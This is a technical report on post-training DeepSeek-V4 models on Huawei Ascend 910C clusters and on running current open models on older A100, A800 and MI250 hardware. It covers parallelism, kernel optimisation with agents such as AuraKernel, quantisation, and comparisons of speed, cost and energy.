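The Shenzhen city government announced the result in June. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists the partners as Huawei and three institutions in the city: the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute (SLAI) and the local campus of Harbin Institute of Technology. The government said the cluster had "at least 1,000" 910Cs. In July the team described its methods in *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which lists 65 contributors.

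The 1,000 figure could mean 500 complete chips, because the team counts each of the 910C's two 64-gigabyte dies as a separate device. It says eight servers have 128 devices, or 16 per server, while vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to running the model on Ascend, lists eight 128-gigabyte chips per server. The city government may have counted either dies or complete chips.

*SLAI T-Rex* doesn't give the number of chips, steps or tokens for the V4-Pro run. It gives more detail about V4-Flash, on which the team developed its method. One supervised V4-Flash run took 800 steps on 64 complete chips, with 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens in each step, and finished without skipped steps or invalid numbers. The run processed at most 839 million tokens, which 64 chips could do in little more than an hour at the utilisation measured for V4-Pro. This is a short test compared with the months that pre-training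 takes, though the team presents it as evidence of long-term stability.

### Spreading 25.6 terabytes over the chips

Full-parameter training of V4-Pro needs 25.6 terabytes at 16 bytes per weight, excluding working memory. That would fill the memory of 200 complete 910Cs. A single CloudMatrix384 could hold it and have almost half its memory left.

The team divided the model's 61 layers into eight pipeline stages of seven or eight layers each. Within each stage, it split the attention layers into slices and distributed the experts over many dies. Several groups of chips trained on different examples and combined their gradients, which is called data parallelism.

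If the 25.6 terabytes were spread evenly over 1,000 chips, each die would hold 13 gigabytes. The measured peak was 52 to 55 of each die's 64 gigabytes. Intermediate results and extra copies of the weights probably account for most of the difference.

Three-quarters of the 25.6 terabytes is optimiser data, which is used only once per step, to update the weights. The team therefore kept this data in the servers' ordinary memory. Moving all of it there would leave 6.4 terabytes of weights and gradients, which would fit on 50 chips if they held nothing else. A smaller organisation could use this method to train V4-Pro on fewer chips than the headline figure suggests, provided its servers have about 19 terabytes of ordinary memory in total.

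### Why the first attempt was slow

Using openly available training recipes, the team at first got 11.67% of the chips' peak speed. Communication between chips took up 52.2% of device time:

| Type of communication | Share of communication time | Share of device time |
|---|---|---|
| Combining results from slices of a layer and from data-parallel groups | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Passing results between pipeline stages | 36.7% | 19.2% |
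| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% | 7.6% |

Expert traffic was the smallest of the three, although it is often the main worry with MoE models and was a likely bottleneck in the larger groups of H20s. Huawei's fast links between servers kept it low. Much of the pipeline time was spent waiting for another stage to finish rather than moving data.

Computation was inefficient too. The 910C has matrix units for large multiplications and vector units for simpler operations on lists of numbers. The matrix units were busy 85% to 95% of the time in ordinary matrix multiplications and in the experts, but only 15% of the time in the backward pass of V4's sparse attention. This operation took 17% of all computing time.

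Sparse attention reduces arithmetic by processing each token against only selected parts of the earlier text, which the chip must first collect from memory. In the team's measurements, the selections for neighbouring tokens overlapped by 99.8%, but the software collected the same parts again for every token.

The rest of the loss came from very small operations. The profile of one training step contains 206,503 launches of kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, and more than half finished in under 20 microseconds. Converting numbers from one format to another accounted for 40,063 launches. The vector units spent about 15% of their running time calculating, and most of the rest loading and storing data.

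Some of this would happen on any hardware. AMD, which adapted V4-Flash training to its own chips, reports that the model's mix of attention types, its unusual connections between layers and its routing each violate an assumption in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. The 11.67% is therefore a poor measure of the 910C itself, because it comes from running a new and complicated model on software that nobody had yet tuned for that model.

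### How the team nearly tripled the speed

Three groups of changes raised utilisation from 11.67% to 34.22%: changes to how work is divided among the chips, to the use of the servers' ordinary memory, and to the kernels.

The team kept each expert whole and cut each attention layer into two slices instead of four, so that fewer chips had to combine attention results. It also gave every pipeline stage several short runs of layers instead of one long run, which reduces the time chips spend waiting for each other. The team rejected DualPipeV, a schedule based on DeepSeek's own work that overlaps expert traffic with computation, because it needs almost twice the memory for weights and gradients, and expert traffic was a small part of the problem.

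Another change was to compute the shared expert during a short wait in every MoE layer. The wait occurs because the chips must work out between them how many tokens each expert will receive before sending any. The shared expert doesn't depend on this step because it processes every token.

Keeping optimiser data in ordinary memory can slow training, because the data has to travel to the chip and back. The team divided the data into blocks, so that while the chip updates one block, it fetches the next and writes back the previous one. The memory freed on the chip can hold more intermediate results, which the chip would otherwise have to recalculate in the backward pass.

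The team reached 2.93 times the original speed. Eliminating all communication time would only have roughly doubled the original speed, so the computation must also have become faster.

### An agent that rewrites kernels

Programmers and language models have much less public kernel code to learn from for Ascend chips than for Nvidia chips. The team built AuraKernel, a language-model agent that rewrites existing Ascend kernels and tests them on real chips.

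AuraKernel begins by choosing how to cut the data into tiles that fit the chip's small internal memories. Loading, arithmetic and writing back can overlap, so the slowest of them sets the pace:

kernel time ≈ max(loading, arithmetic, writing back, control)

A solver looks for the tile sizes that minimize this maximum. On ordinary matrix multiplication, better tile sizes alone cut running time by 6.55%.

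The language model then proposes a change to the code, and the system compiles it and checks the results against a test that the model cannot edit. If the results are correct, the system measures the speed and keeps the new version only if the time falls by at least 2%, since smaller differences could be noise. The model may not move work outside the part being timed, because that would make a kernel look faster without speeding up training. When a line of attempts stops producing gains, the agent returns to an earlier working version and tries something else. It saves successful changes for use on later kernels.

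AuraKernel made the backward pass of sparse attention 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast by processing neighbouring tokens together and fetching their shared text once. Across 14 simpler kernels, the average speed-up was 2.06 times and the largest was 11.9 times.

The team saved more time by merging small operations than from the agent's work on the attention backward pass, which saved little more than one second. Each merged kernel keeps intermediate results inside the chip instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. Merging seven groups of operations cut their combined time from 10.2 to 3.5 seconds, in a training step with about 40 seconds of computation. Removing needless data movement takes a lot of work and requires people who know the chip well, but the engineering is familiar and each kernel has to be written only once.

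### The training itself

The team trained the models for operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as staff rosters, delivery routes and warehouse locations. Each model reads a description of a problem and writes a program for Gurobi, a commercial solver, which finds the best plan. Three of the four benchmarks test whether the program gets the right answer, and the fourth, B4O-ORGEval, tests whether the program's mathematical structure matches a reference.

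Training had two stages. In continued pre-training, the model learned to predict text from a pool of about 100,000 documents on operations research, mixed with mathematics, code and general English. The pool included papers, textbook material and synthetic problems with solutions checked by Gurobi. When the team trained V4-Flash on operations research alone, the model lost 10 to 15 points on general tests and did not improve at operations research.

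In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learned from 10,000 worked problems that V4-Flash helped generate. One AI tool repaired mistakes, another reviewed the repairs, and a final check ran the programs, which 8,881 of the 10,000 samples passed. Cleaning the data helped more than adding more of it. Training on 50,000 uncleaned samples lowered V4-Flash's score on OptiBench, one of the four tests, from 63.3% to 58.7%, while training on the cleaned set raised it to 64.2%.

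The reported averages for the two models are not directly comparable. V4-Flash's average rose from 60.54% to 71.81% with one attempt per problem, while V4-Pro's rose from 70.16% to 77.33% with four attempts per problem, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. The team also published four-attempt scores for V4-Flash, so the table can use the same measure for both models.

| Average of the four tests | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning only | Both stages |
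|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro, four attempts | 70.2% | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| V4-Flash, four attempts | 70.1% | 72.2% | 78.9% |
| V4-Flash, one attempt | 60.5% | 66.4% | 71.8% |
| V4-Flash, one attempt, five examples in the prompt | 76.0% | 77.8% | 79.2% |

The two original models did equally well on these problems, but after training, V4-Flash scored 1.6 points higher than V4-Pro. A company that wanted a planning assistant would have had no reason to train V4-Pro, which has more than five times as many weights, so the V4-Pro run is useful mainly as a test of the hardware.

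With one attempt, V4-Flash gained 5.9 points from supervised fine-tuning and another 5.4 from adding continued pre-training. V4-Pro gained 6.6 points from supervised fine-tuning but only 0.6 from adding continued pre-training, a difference that could be chance. The team did not study continued pre-training separately on V4-Pro, so it is unclear whether the larger model had already learned the material or the settings were wrong for it.

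The last row of the table is the least favorable to the project. Five worked examples in the prompt raised the original V4-Flash from 60.5% to 76.0%, well above what it reached through training without examples. When both versions had the examples, training added 3.2 points. Many of the original model's failures were errors in the form of its answers. In one case, it put formatting marks around the code, so the program would not run. Examples in a prompt can correct such errors without any training hardware.

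With five examples in the prompt, V4-Flash still improved from 71.6% to 84.5% on B4O-ORGEval after training, so it had learned something about the structure of these problems that the examples did not supply.

Neither model lost much general ability. V4-Flash fell by less than two points on the tests where it got worse. V4-Pro improved from 70% to 86.7% on the 2025 AIME, but that is only five more correct answers out of 30. Training on warehouse problems is unlikely to have made the model much better at contest mathematics.

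### What the run proves about Chinese chips

When the city government announced the result, Tom's Hardware objected that the announcement included no benchmarks, running time, comparison with Nvidia hardware or measure of efficiency, and described it as part of "a series of dubious claims" from the Chinese state. The July paper reports benchmark scores and utilisation, and its profiles of individual kernels are detailed enough to make the 34.22% utilisation figure credible. It doesn't give the running time or a comparison with the same job on Nvidia chips.

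A rough estimate can stand in for the running time. The 910C's peak speed in BF16 is about 750 teraFLOP/s, half its INT8 speed. At 34.22% utilisation, one chip can train V4-Pro at this rate:

0.3422 × 750 trillion ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 873 tokens per second

For the supervised stage, the table assumes the recipe from the main V4-Flash experiment, which had 220 steps and at most 231 million tokens. It also assumes the same utilisation for every cluster size.

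| Cluster of complete 910Cs | Utilisation | Supervised stage | 1 billion tokens | 33 trillion tokens (pre-training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 11.67% | 34 minutes | 2.4 hours | 9 years |
| 384 | 34.22% | 11 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 34.22% | 4 minutes | 19 minutes | 14 months |

Real runs take longer because the chips must also load the model, save checkpoints and recover from faults. But the supervised stage is so small that even the slow original software would have finished it in an afternoon on one CloudMatrix384. The cluster has to be large because training needs so much memory. The months of optimisation matter most to anyone training on far more text.

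Doubts about Ascend are strongest for pre-training. Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* that DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend. The company went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's software.

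Huawei has since said that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training (Baptista, Reuters, April 2026). The share is unknown, as Quartz (2026) pointed out, and most of the training may have been done on Nvidia chips.

The Shenzhen project addresses one of DeepSeek's complaints fairly well, since traffic between experts added little overhead on CloudMatrix384. It provides little evidence about instability over long periods, because the 800-step V4-Flash run covered about one forty-thousandth as many tokens as V4-Pro's pre-training. A fault that occurs once a week would probably not have appeared in that run, but would interrupt a 14-month run about sixty times.

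The project also left out reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used heavily in V4's own post-training. The team lists reinforcement learning for agents as future work. The project did not try LoRA, which needs far less memory, so its results can't show whether planning problems required changing every weight.

### What others can reuse

The team says it has released its prompt templates, training schedules, monitoring code and the templates for its data-cleaning tools. It planned to release the optimised kernels separately. The Hugging Face page for *SLAI T-Rex* linked to no models or datasets the day after publication, but the revised paper links to models and code on its first page.

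The kernels would be the hardest part for another group to reproduce. Without them, an organisation with a CloudMatrix384 could start from the same public recipes as the Shenzhen team and train at perhaps a third of the speed, which is enough for fine-tuning. It would still need engineers who can split a model of this size across hundreds of chips and diagnose failed runs.

Running the fine-tuned model takes much less hardware than training it. vLLM lists two servers, with 16 complete 910Cs in total, for a version of V4-Pro with four-bit weights. If a group with a large cluster publishes its fine-tuned weights, an organisation with two such servers can compress them to four bits in the same way and run the model.

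## A100-generation cards with current open models

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, two years before its first data-centre chip with FP8 arithmetic. Eight cards of that generation can run the July 2026 update of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which overtook the larger V4-Pro, at about 217 tokens per second for a single request. They therefore have enough speed and memory for some of the best open models. Software is the bigger difficulty, because developers write code for new models with newer chips in mind.

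### What the A100 has and what it lacks

Nvidia's data sheet lists versions with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory. The table compares them with the 96-gigabyte H20.

| | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 312 | 148 |
| INT8 arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | 624 | 624 | 296 |
| FP8 arithmetic (teraFLOP/s) | none | none | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,555 | 2,039 | 4,000 |
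| NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | 600 | 600 | 900 |

The A100 has twice the H20's BF16 speed and half its memory bandwidth, so it should be better at prefill and fine-tuning and worse at decode. The A800, which Nvidia made for China, differs from the A100 only in its slower NVLink, which runs at 400 gigabytes per second.

The A100's matrix circuits support formats including BF16, eight-bit integers and four-bit integers, but not FP8 or FP4, according to a list from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory. The four-bit integer circuits are little help because they need both weights and inputs in four bits, and rounding inputs that coarsely usually reduces accuracy too much.

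Recent models also use FP8 and FP4, which the A100 lacks hardware support for, outside their weights. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a KV cache stored mostly in FP8 and an indexer that computes in FP4. The indexer is the part of attention that picks which earlier text to read. An A100 has to replace or imitate both the FP8 storage and the FP4 computation.

### Converting weights to INT8

DeepSeek published R1 in FP8 in January 2025. The obvious way to run it on A100s was to convert the weights to BF16, which doubled their size to 1.34 terabytes, slightly more than two machines with eight 80-gigabyte cards each can hold.

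Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, converted the BF16 weights again, to INT8, which the A100 computes at twice its BF16 speed. The conversion divides each weight *w* by a scale *s* and rounds the result to a whole number:

*s* = largest absolute weight in the group ÷ 127

Meituan's *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model* compares two ways of grouping the weights. Block-wise conversion uses a separate scale for each 128-by-128 block of weights. Channel-wise conversion uses one scale for each column, so a single very large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole column. Channel-wise conversion is faster, though, because the chip can add up all the whole-number products for a column and apply the scale once at the end, while with block-wise conversion it must rescale after every 128 products.

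| DeepSeek-R1 on 32 A100s | Tokens per second | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, one copy on 32 cards | 3,342 | 95.5 | 87.1 |
| INT8 block-wise, two copies on 16 cards each | 4,450 | 95.8 | 87.1 |
| INT8 channel-wise, two copies on 16 cards each | 5,036 | 95.6 | 87.2 |

Some of the 50% gain probably comes from spreading each copy over two machines instead of four, which reduces slow traffic between machines. The accuracy tests cover school mathematics and multiple-choice general knowledge, and are too easy for R1 to show small losses. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) cites a much larger study by Kurtic and colleagues, with over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, in which INT8 reduced scores by 1% to 3%.

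The faster version produced 157 tokens per second per card. Later in 2025, Ant Group got 675 to 714 from each H20 with the same model. The H20's higher bandwidth accounts for a factor of two at most, so much of the remaining gap must come from Ant Group's better software and use of speculative decoding.

### Storing weights in four bits

INT8 is a poor choice for models such as V4-Pro, whose expert weights come in four bits, because it doubles the memory those weights need. An A100 can keep them in four bits, as the H20 does, and convert them to BF16 just before multiplying. It then calculates at its ordinary BF16 speed but reads a quarter as many bytes as it would for BF16 weights.

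With four-bit weights, an 80-gigabyte A100 reaches its arithmetic limit when each expert receives about 38 tokens, compared with about 18 on the H20. Adding users therefore keeps raising throughput up to a higher number of users on an A100 than on an H20.

SGLang's *DeepSeek R1* recommends 32 A100s to run R1 in BF16, 16 in INT8 and eight with four-bit weights. R1 was not trained for four bits, so compression could reduce its quality. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) measured the effect on DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture. With a common four-bit version, scores fell from 60.5 to 59.1 on GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), from 49.7 to 47.9 on a coding test, and from 57.9 to 53.3 on a mathematics contest, where repeated runs varied by three or four points. A two-bit version scored 46.8 on GPQA.

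### DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on A800s

The developer yobo2u has published a version of V4-Flash for the A100 and A800. It keeps the experts in FP4, converts everything else to BF16 and takes 173 gigabytes. On eight A800s, it answered 900 test requests without errors, with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. For a single request, the first token took an average of 0.3 seconds to arrive. With 16 requests at once, the cards produced 1,232 tokens per second in total, or 77 per request.

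Much of this speed comes from speculative decoding. Each pass through the model yielded about four tokens on average, so the cards made only about 54 passes per second. The yield rose from about three tokens per pass with 1,000-token prompts to about five with 128,000-token prompts.

*Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language-model agent called MetaInfer adapted V4-Flash to the A800. The agent started from a public A100 version that ran out of memory on long texts because it converted whole FP8 matrices before multiplying them. The agent wrote a kernel that converts one small tile at a time and uses it immediately. Across 45 combinations of prompt length, answer length and number of users, the agent's changes cut the time per output token by an average of 6.7%, although the time to first token rose by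 4.8%.

The second model, GLM-5.3-Flash from Z.ai, was harder. It has 320 billion total and 18 billion active parameters, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026). SGLang supported it on the day of release, but not on the A100's generation. Three parts of its sparse attention needed the newer Hopper generation (H100, H200 and H20):

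- the DeepGEMM kernel that scores earlier parts of the text
- the kernel that picks the highest scores, which relies on groups of cores sharing data in a way that Hopper introduced
- FlashMLA, which computes attention over the selected parts

MetaInfer replaced these with kernels in Triton, a language that runs on many kinds of GPU. The A800 stores FP8 numbers as plain bytes, and the new kernels decode them in software. The experts are also in FP8, and for them the agent adapted Marlin, a kernel that converts compressed weights during multiplication. The complete model then ran on eight A800s, but Chen, Mi and colleagues tested it only with short requests and reported no speeds.

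Both model families therefore have substitutes for their attention kernels, but the speed of these substitutes varies. With eight users and prompts of 2,000 tokens, MetaInfer's V4-Flash took seven seconds to produce a first token, which is slow for such short prompts.

### A similar result on AMD's MI250

AMD's MI250, released in 2021, also lacks FP8 and FP4 arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes running V4-Flash on four MI250s, which have eight processor dies in total, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. The table compares decode speeds per request.

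| Requests at once | Eight A800s, yobo2u, with speculative decoding | A800s, MetaInfer | Eight MI250 dies, no speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 217 | – | 89 |
| 2 | – | 48 | 54 |
| 4 | – | 40 | 47 |
| 8 | – | 30 | 42 |
| 16 | 77 | – | 37 |
| 64 | – | – | 21 |

The AMD cards also process prompts at about 10,400 tokens per second. They run more passes per second than the A800s with about a fifth less memory bandwidth, so better software could probably speed up the A800s too.

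One of Huang's decode methods might work on the A100. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Doubling them gives whole numbers, which INT8 circuits can multiply exactly. The inputs still have to be rounded to INT8, but the chip can use its faster eight-bit arithmetic while the weights stay in four bits.

The project also shows that speed alone is weak evidence that a conversion works. An early version reached about 60 tokens per second but gave wrong results, because one kernel returned parts of its output in the wrong order. The first correct versions on four dies ran at only 14 to 20 tokens per second. Most of the later improvement came from a faster way of combining results between dies, which raised the speed from 25.5 to 60.2.

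### How many cards the models need

V4-Pro would grow from 865 gigabytes to roughly 900 if everything except the experts were in BF16. The table uses 80-gigabyte cards, and the decode ceiling is for one request without speculative decoding.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a form the A100 can use | 173 GB | about 900 GB |
| Fewest cards that hold the weights | 3 | 12 |
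| Practical number of cards | 4 | 16 |
| Memory left per card | 37 GB | 24 GB |
| Weights read per token | about 17 GB | about 62 GB |
| Decode ceiling (tokens/s) | about 490 | about 520 |

The practical card counts leave room for the KV cache and allow every layer to be split evenly. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 in vLLM* puts V4-Pro's cache for a million-token request at 9.62 GiB in BF16, or about half that in FP8 and FP4. Each card needs a full copy. If the server reserves 15% of memory for other uses, as in yobo2u's setup, sixteen cards have room for one such request in BF16, or two if the software stores the cache compactly.

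In practice, software may leave less room. V4-Pro's weights leave about 30 gigabytes free per card on eight H200s, and Nvidia's vLLM recipe for that setup limits requests to 86,016 tokens.

Decode will also be far slower than the theoretical maximum. Eight A800s could in theory make about 980 passes per second with V4-Flash but made about 54. V4-Pro has 61 layers and V4-Flash has 43. If each layer took equally long, sixteen cards would run V4-Pro at about 38 tokens per second before speculative decoding, and traffic between the two machines would lower that. Sixteen H20s also produced 38 tokens per second in a test.

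DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes 511 gigabytes, or 64 per card on eight A100s, which leaves very little free memory. Moving its lookup tables to system memory would free almost 200 gigabytes on the cards. The software would also have to decode a cache that stores the last 128 tokens in FP8 and older ones in FP4, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes.

Moonshot publishes the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 in INT4, and Nvidia serves it on H200s with the Marlin kernels, which also run on A100s. The model takes about 595 gigabytes, or 74 of the 80 gigabytes on each card when split across eight A100s. That leaves too little memory for serving unless some weights move to system memory, so sixteen cards are the safer choice. Kimi K3 takes 1,560 gigabytes, so it needs at least twenty cards for the weights alone, which means three or four eight-card machines.

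### Fine-tuning on A100s

Training works in BF16, so the missing formats matter less than in serving. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes an open-source program for post-training, including reinforcement learning, that supports the A100 with all FP8 features turned off. In BF16, V4-Flash takes 568 gigabytes, which would leave only 9 gigabytes on each of eight cards for everything else. LoRA training on eight A100s therefore requires software that keeps the frozen weights compressed or moves some weights to system memory.

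The estimates below assume that the cards do useful work at 30% of their peak BF16 speed. The last row is for a model with 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.

| Job | A100s (80 GB) | Tokens per second | 5 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on V4-Flash | 8 | 14,400 | 6 minutes | 19 hours |
| LoRA on V4-Pro | 16 | 7,600 | 11 minutes | 36 hours |
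| Full-parameter, trillion-parameter model | 256 | 125,000 | 40 seconds | 2.2 hours |

Utilization may be below 30% at first. The Shenzhen team that trained V4-Pro on Ascend chips started at under 12%, and at that rate a billion tokens of LoRA training on V4-Flash would take two days. By the same estimate, sixteen A100s should be about twice as fast as sixteen H20s.

Eight A800s could also run reinforcement learning on V4-Flash. Each step in LMSYS's Kimi K3 run involved generating 262,000 tokens. At the rate measured for 16 requests, the A800s could generate that many with V4-Flash in about three and a half minutes, and training on those tokens would take another 18 seconds. All 60 steps would take about four hours, or two days if overheads made the run ten times slower. Generation and training would have to take turns using the same memory.

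Full-parameter training of a trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter. That would fill 200 A100s, or 25 machines, before allowing for working memory, so 256 cards is close to the minimum. Keeping the optimiser's data in ordinary memory would take a total of 12 terabytes across the servers and leave 4 terabytes on the cards, which would fill 50 of them before working memory.

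### How many A100s there are and how long they will last

Nvidia does not publish unit sales of the A100. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. If all arrived and still work, they could form 12,500 groups of eight, each able to serve V4-Flash. Chinese owners may keep using cards that arrived lawfully.

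The cards are still practical to run despite their age, though large jobs need spares. On a cluster of about 16,000 A100s, Meta's engineers counted 6.5 failures per thousand days of server operation. At that rate, a V4-Pro service on two servers would be interrupted about every eleven weeks, and a training run on 32 servers about every five days. Older cards may fail more often.

An A100 with NVLink draws up to 400 watts, and Nvidia's own eight-card server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the server at full power for a year costs about $5,700. Cloud companies have limited power and rack space, so they have a reason to replace working A100s once newer chips can earn more in the same space. The retired cards can then go to smaller organisations, where an old server may be good enough if electricity is cheap.

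General software support is still good. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) examined a vLLM release from August 2026 and found INT8 kernels for the A100's generation and an older one. The release had no INT8 kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, where vLLM uses FP8 instead. As owners of new chips stop using INT8, fewer people will have a reason to publish INT8 models, so A100 owners will more often have to convert weights themselves.

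Support for new models is the weaker point. vLLM's original V4 code mainly targeted Hopper and Blackwell. yobo2u's version runs only on one release of SGLang with a special patch, so owners who install it may have to wait for an updated patch before they can use later improvements.

Nvidia will eventually drop the A100 from new versions of CUDA, the software that all these programs use. It dropped its 2017 generation in August 2025, and if it again waits eight years, support for the A100 would end in 2028. Existing versions would keep working, so the cards could still run every model already adapted to them.

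## Speed, cost and energy across the hardware

The disadvantage of using older hardware depends mostly on how many people share it. For a single user, eight H20s generate text about 70% as fast as Nvidia's B300s and may cost less per token. For a service running many coding agents, Nvidia's GB300 racks serve about 40 times as many agents per chip as the H200.

### The cases side by side

"Output per chip" covers only decode and appears with the speed each user gets. An asterisk marks a figure that can't be compared directly with the rest of its column.

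| Hardware | Model and weights | Chips | One request (tokens/s) | Output per chip (tokens/s) | Largest context (tokens) | Training shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 with 180 GiB of system memory | V4-Flash, FP4 | 1 | 22–25 | 22–25, one user | about 60,000 | LoRA on DeepSeek-V3, two RTX 4090s* |
| L4 | V4-Flash, FP4 | 8 | – | 11 at 11 per user | 1.1 million, shared* | none |
| A800 | V4-Flash, FP4 and BF16 | 8 | 217 | 154 at 77 per user | 128,000 | none for current models |
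| H20 | V4-Pro, FP4 and FP8 | 8 to 32 | 271 | 584 at 37 per user | 1 million | models of up to 14 billion parameters* |
| Ascend 910C | R1, INT8 | 256 | 67* | 974 at 41 per user* | 128,000, with V3.2* | full-parameter, V4-Pro |
| Ascend 950DT | V4.1-Flash, FP4 and FP8 | – | 332* | – | 98,440 on average* | none |
| B300, for reference | V4-Pro, FP4 | – | 384 | 5,266 at 38 per user* | – | LoRA on Kimi K3, 64 GB300s* |

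The 910C gave each user 67 tokens per second with eight requests per chip, so a request running alone might be faster. The L4's context figure is the total cache for all users. The B300's 5,266 probably includes prompt tokens, as SemiAnalysis' other rates do.

### DeepSeek-R1 on the H100, H200 and B300

DeepSeek-R1 is an old model, but it has public results from the same test on three Nvidia chips. The rates below come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, and count prompt and answer tokens together. Prompts have about 8,000 tokens and answers about 1,000, so about one token in nine is output.

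| Speed per user (tokens/s) | H100 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 116 | 1,388 | 2,207 |
| 50 | 74 | 982 | 1,779 |
| 75 | 50 | 647 | 1,457 |
| 100 | 26 | 249 | 1,221 |
| 150 | – | – | 862 |
| Highest rate at any speed | 1,376 | 2,965 | 15,868 |
| Cost per million tokens at 50 | $4.38 | $0.34 | $0.35 |

At 50 tokens per second per user, the H200 is as cheap per token as the B300. The H100 has a thirteenth of the H200's throughput, a gap too large to be explained by the differences between the chips. Both have the same arithmetic speed, and the H200 has only 1.4 times the bandwidth and 1.8 times the memory.

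Much of the gap comes from R1's size. In FP8 it takes about 671 gigabytes of memory, and eight H100s have 640. Microsoft therefore uses 16 H100s in two servers, which have to exchange data over the slow network between them. Eight H200s hold the whole model in one server.

SemiAnalysis also tested the H100 less thoroughly than the H200. It ran 72 configurations on the H100 in one week of February 2026, all with Dynamo, Nvidia's program for spreading a model over several servers. It ran 161 on the H200, some as late as May, and the H200's best result at 50 tokens per second used SGLang without Dynamo.

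Other results suggest how fast the H100 could be. *Blackwell Dominates*, from the GPU rental company CloudRift, compared eight-chip servers on three models that fit on eight H100s. The H200s were 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the H100s. The SGLang team's R1 test on H100s, which Huawei used as a comparison for the 910C, reached 6,288 prompt tokens or 2,172 output tokens per second per chip. With eight prompt tokens for each output token, that is about 5,200 combined tokens per second per chip, nearly four times the highest H100 rate in the table, though each user got only about 17 tokens per second.

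The chip probably accounts for a factor of two, and the software and the split across servers for the remaining factor of six or seven. With better tuning, an H100 might reach about 500 tokens per second at 50 tokens per second per user. Owners of 80-gigabyte cards still have to split the FP8 model across servers, so tuning can't eliminate all of the loss.

Newer models raise the same problem. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* doesn't rank any Hopper chips (H100, H200 or H20). SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this partly to K3's size and partly to the lack of Hopper kernels tuned for it. Software tuning can matter more than the chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*, software changes raised V4-Pro's throughput on AMD's MI355X from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip in 26 days, although the first version barely worked.

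### Cost and energy per million output tokens

Most published rates for the older hardware cover decode alone, but reading the prompt also takes chip time. With the benchmark's mix of eight prompt tokens to one output token, and nothing cached:

chip-seconds per output token = 1 ÷ decode rate + 8 ÷ prefill rate

Multiplying by the hourly price or the power of a chip gives cost and energy. The hourly prices for Nvidia's newer chips are from SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B — B300 vs RTX PRO 6000 Performance per Dollar* and estimate what a large cloud company pays to own and run them. The other assumptions are:

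- RTX 5090: a $6,400 computer that runs continuously for three years and draws 0.9 kilowatts, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The price includes $1,999 for the card, $1,500 for other parts, and 192 gigabytes of memory at $15 per gigabyte. That is five times the $3 that Wang and colleagues assumed, because TechRadar's *Deepseek may have found a way to solve the RAM crisis* reports a fivefold rise in ten weeks. Prefill runs at 4,000 tokens per second, the most that PCIe allows.
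- A800: $0.60 per hour, a guess at half the H100's price, and 0.81 kilowatts, an eighth of Nvidia's A100 server. Prefill runs at 30% of peak speed, or 3,600 tokens per second.
- H20: $0.78 per hour, from Ant Group's 2025 figure of 5.64 yuan, and the same power as the A800. Prefill runs at the best measured rate, 1,056 tokens per second per card.
- 910C: $1.17 per hour, the H100's price, as a placeholder, and 1.46 kilowatts, its share of a CloudMatrix384.
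- B300: $2.26 per hour and 1.9 kilowatts, the power implied by the rates per chip and per megawatt in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison*. One token in nine counts as output.

| Hardware and model | Output per chip, prompts included (tokens/s) | Cost per million output tokens | Energy per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, V4-Flash | 22 | $4.20 | 11 kWh |
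| A800, V4-Flash | 115 | $1.45 | 2.0 kWh |
| H20, V4-Pro | 108 | $2.00 | 2.1 kWh |
| Ascend 910C, R1 | 410 | $0.80 | 1.0 kWh |
| B300, V4-Pro | 585 | $1.07 | 0.9 kWh |

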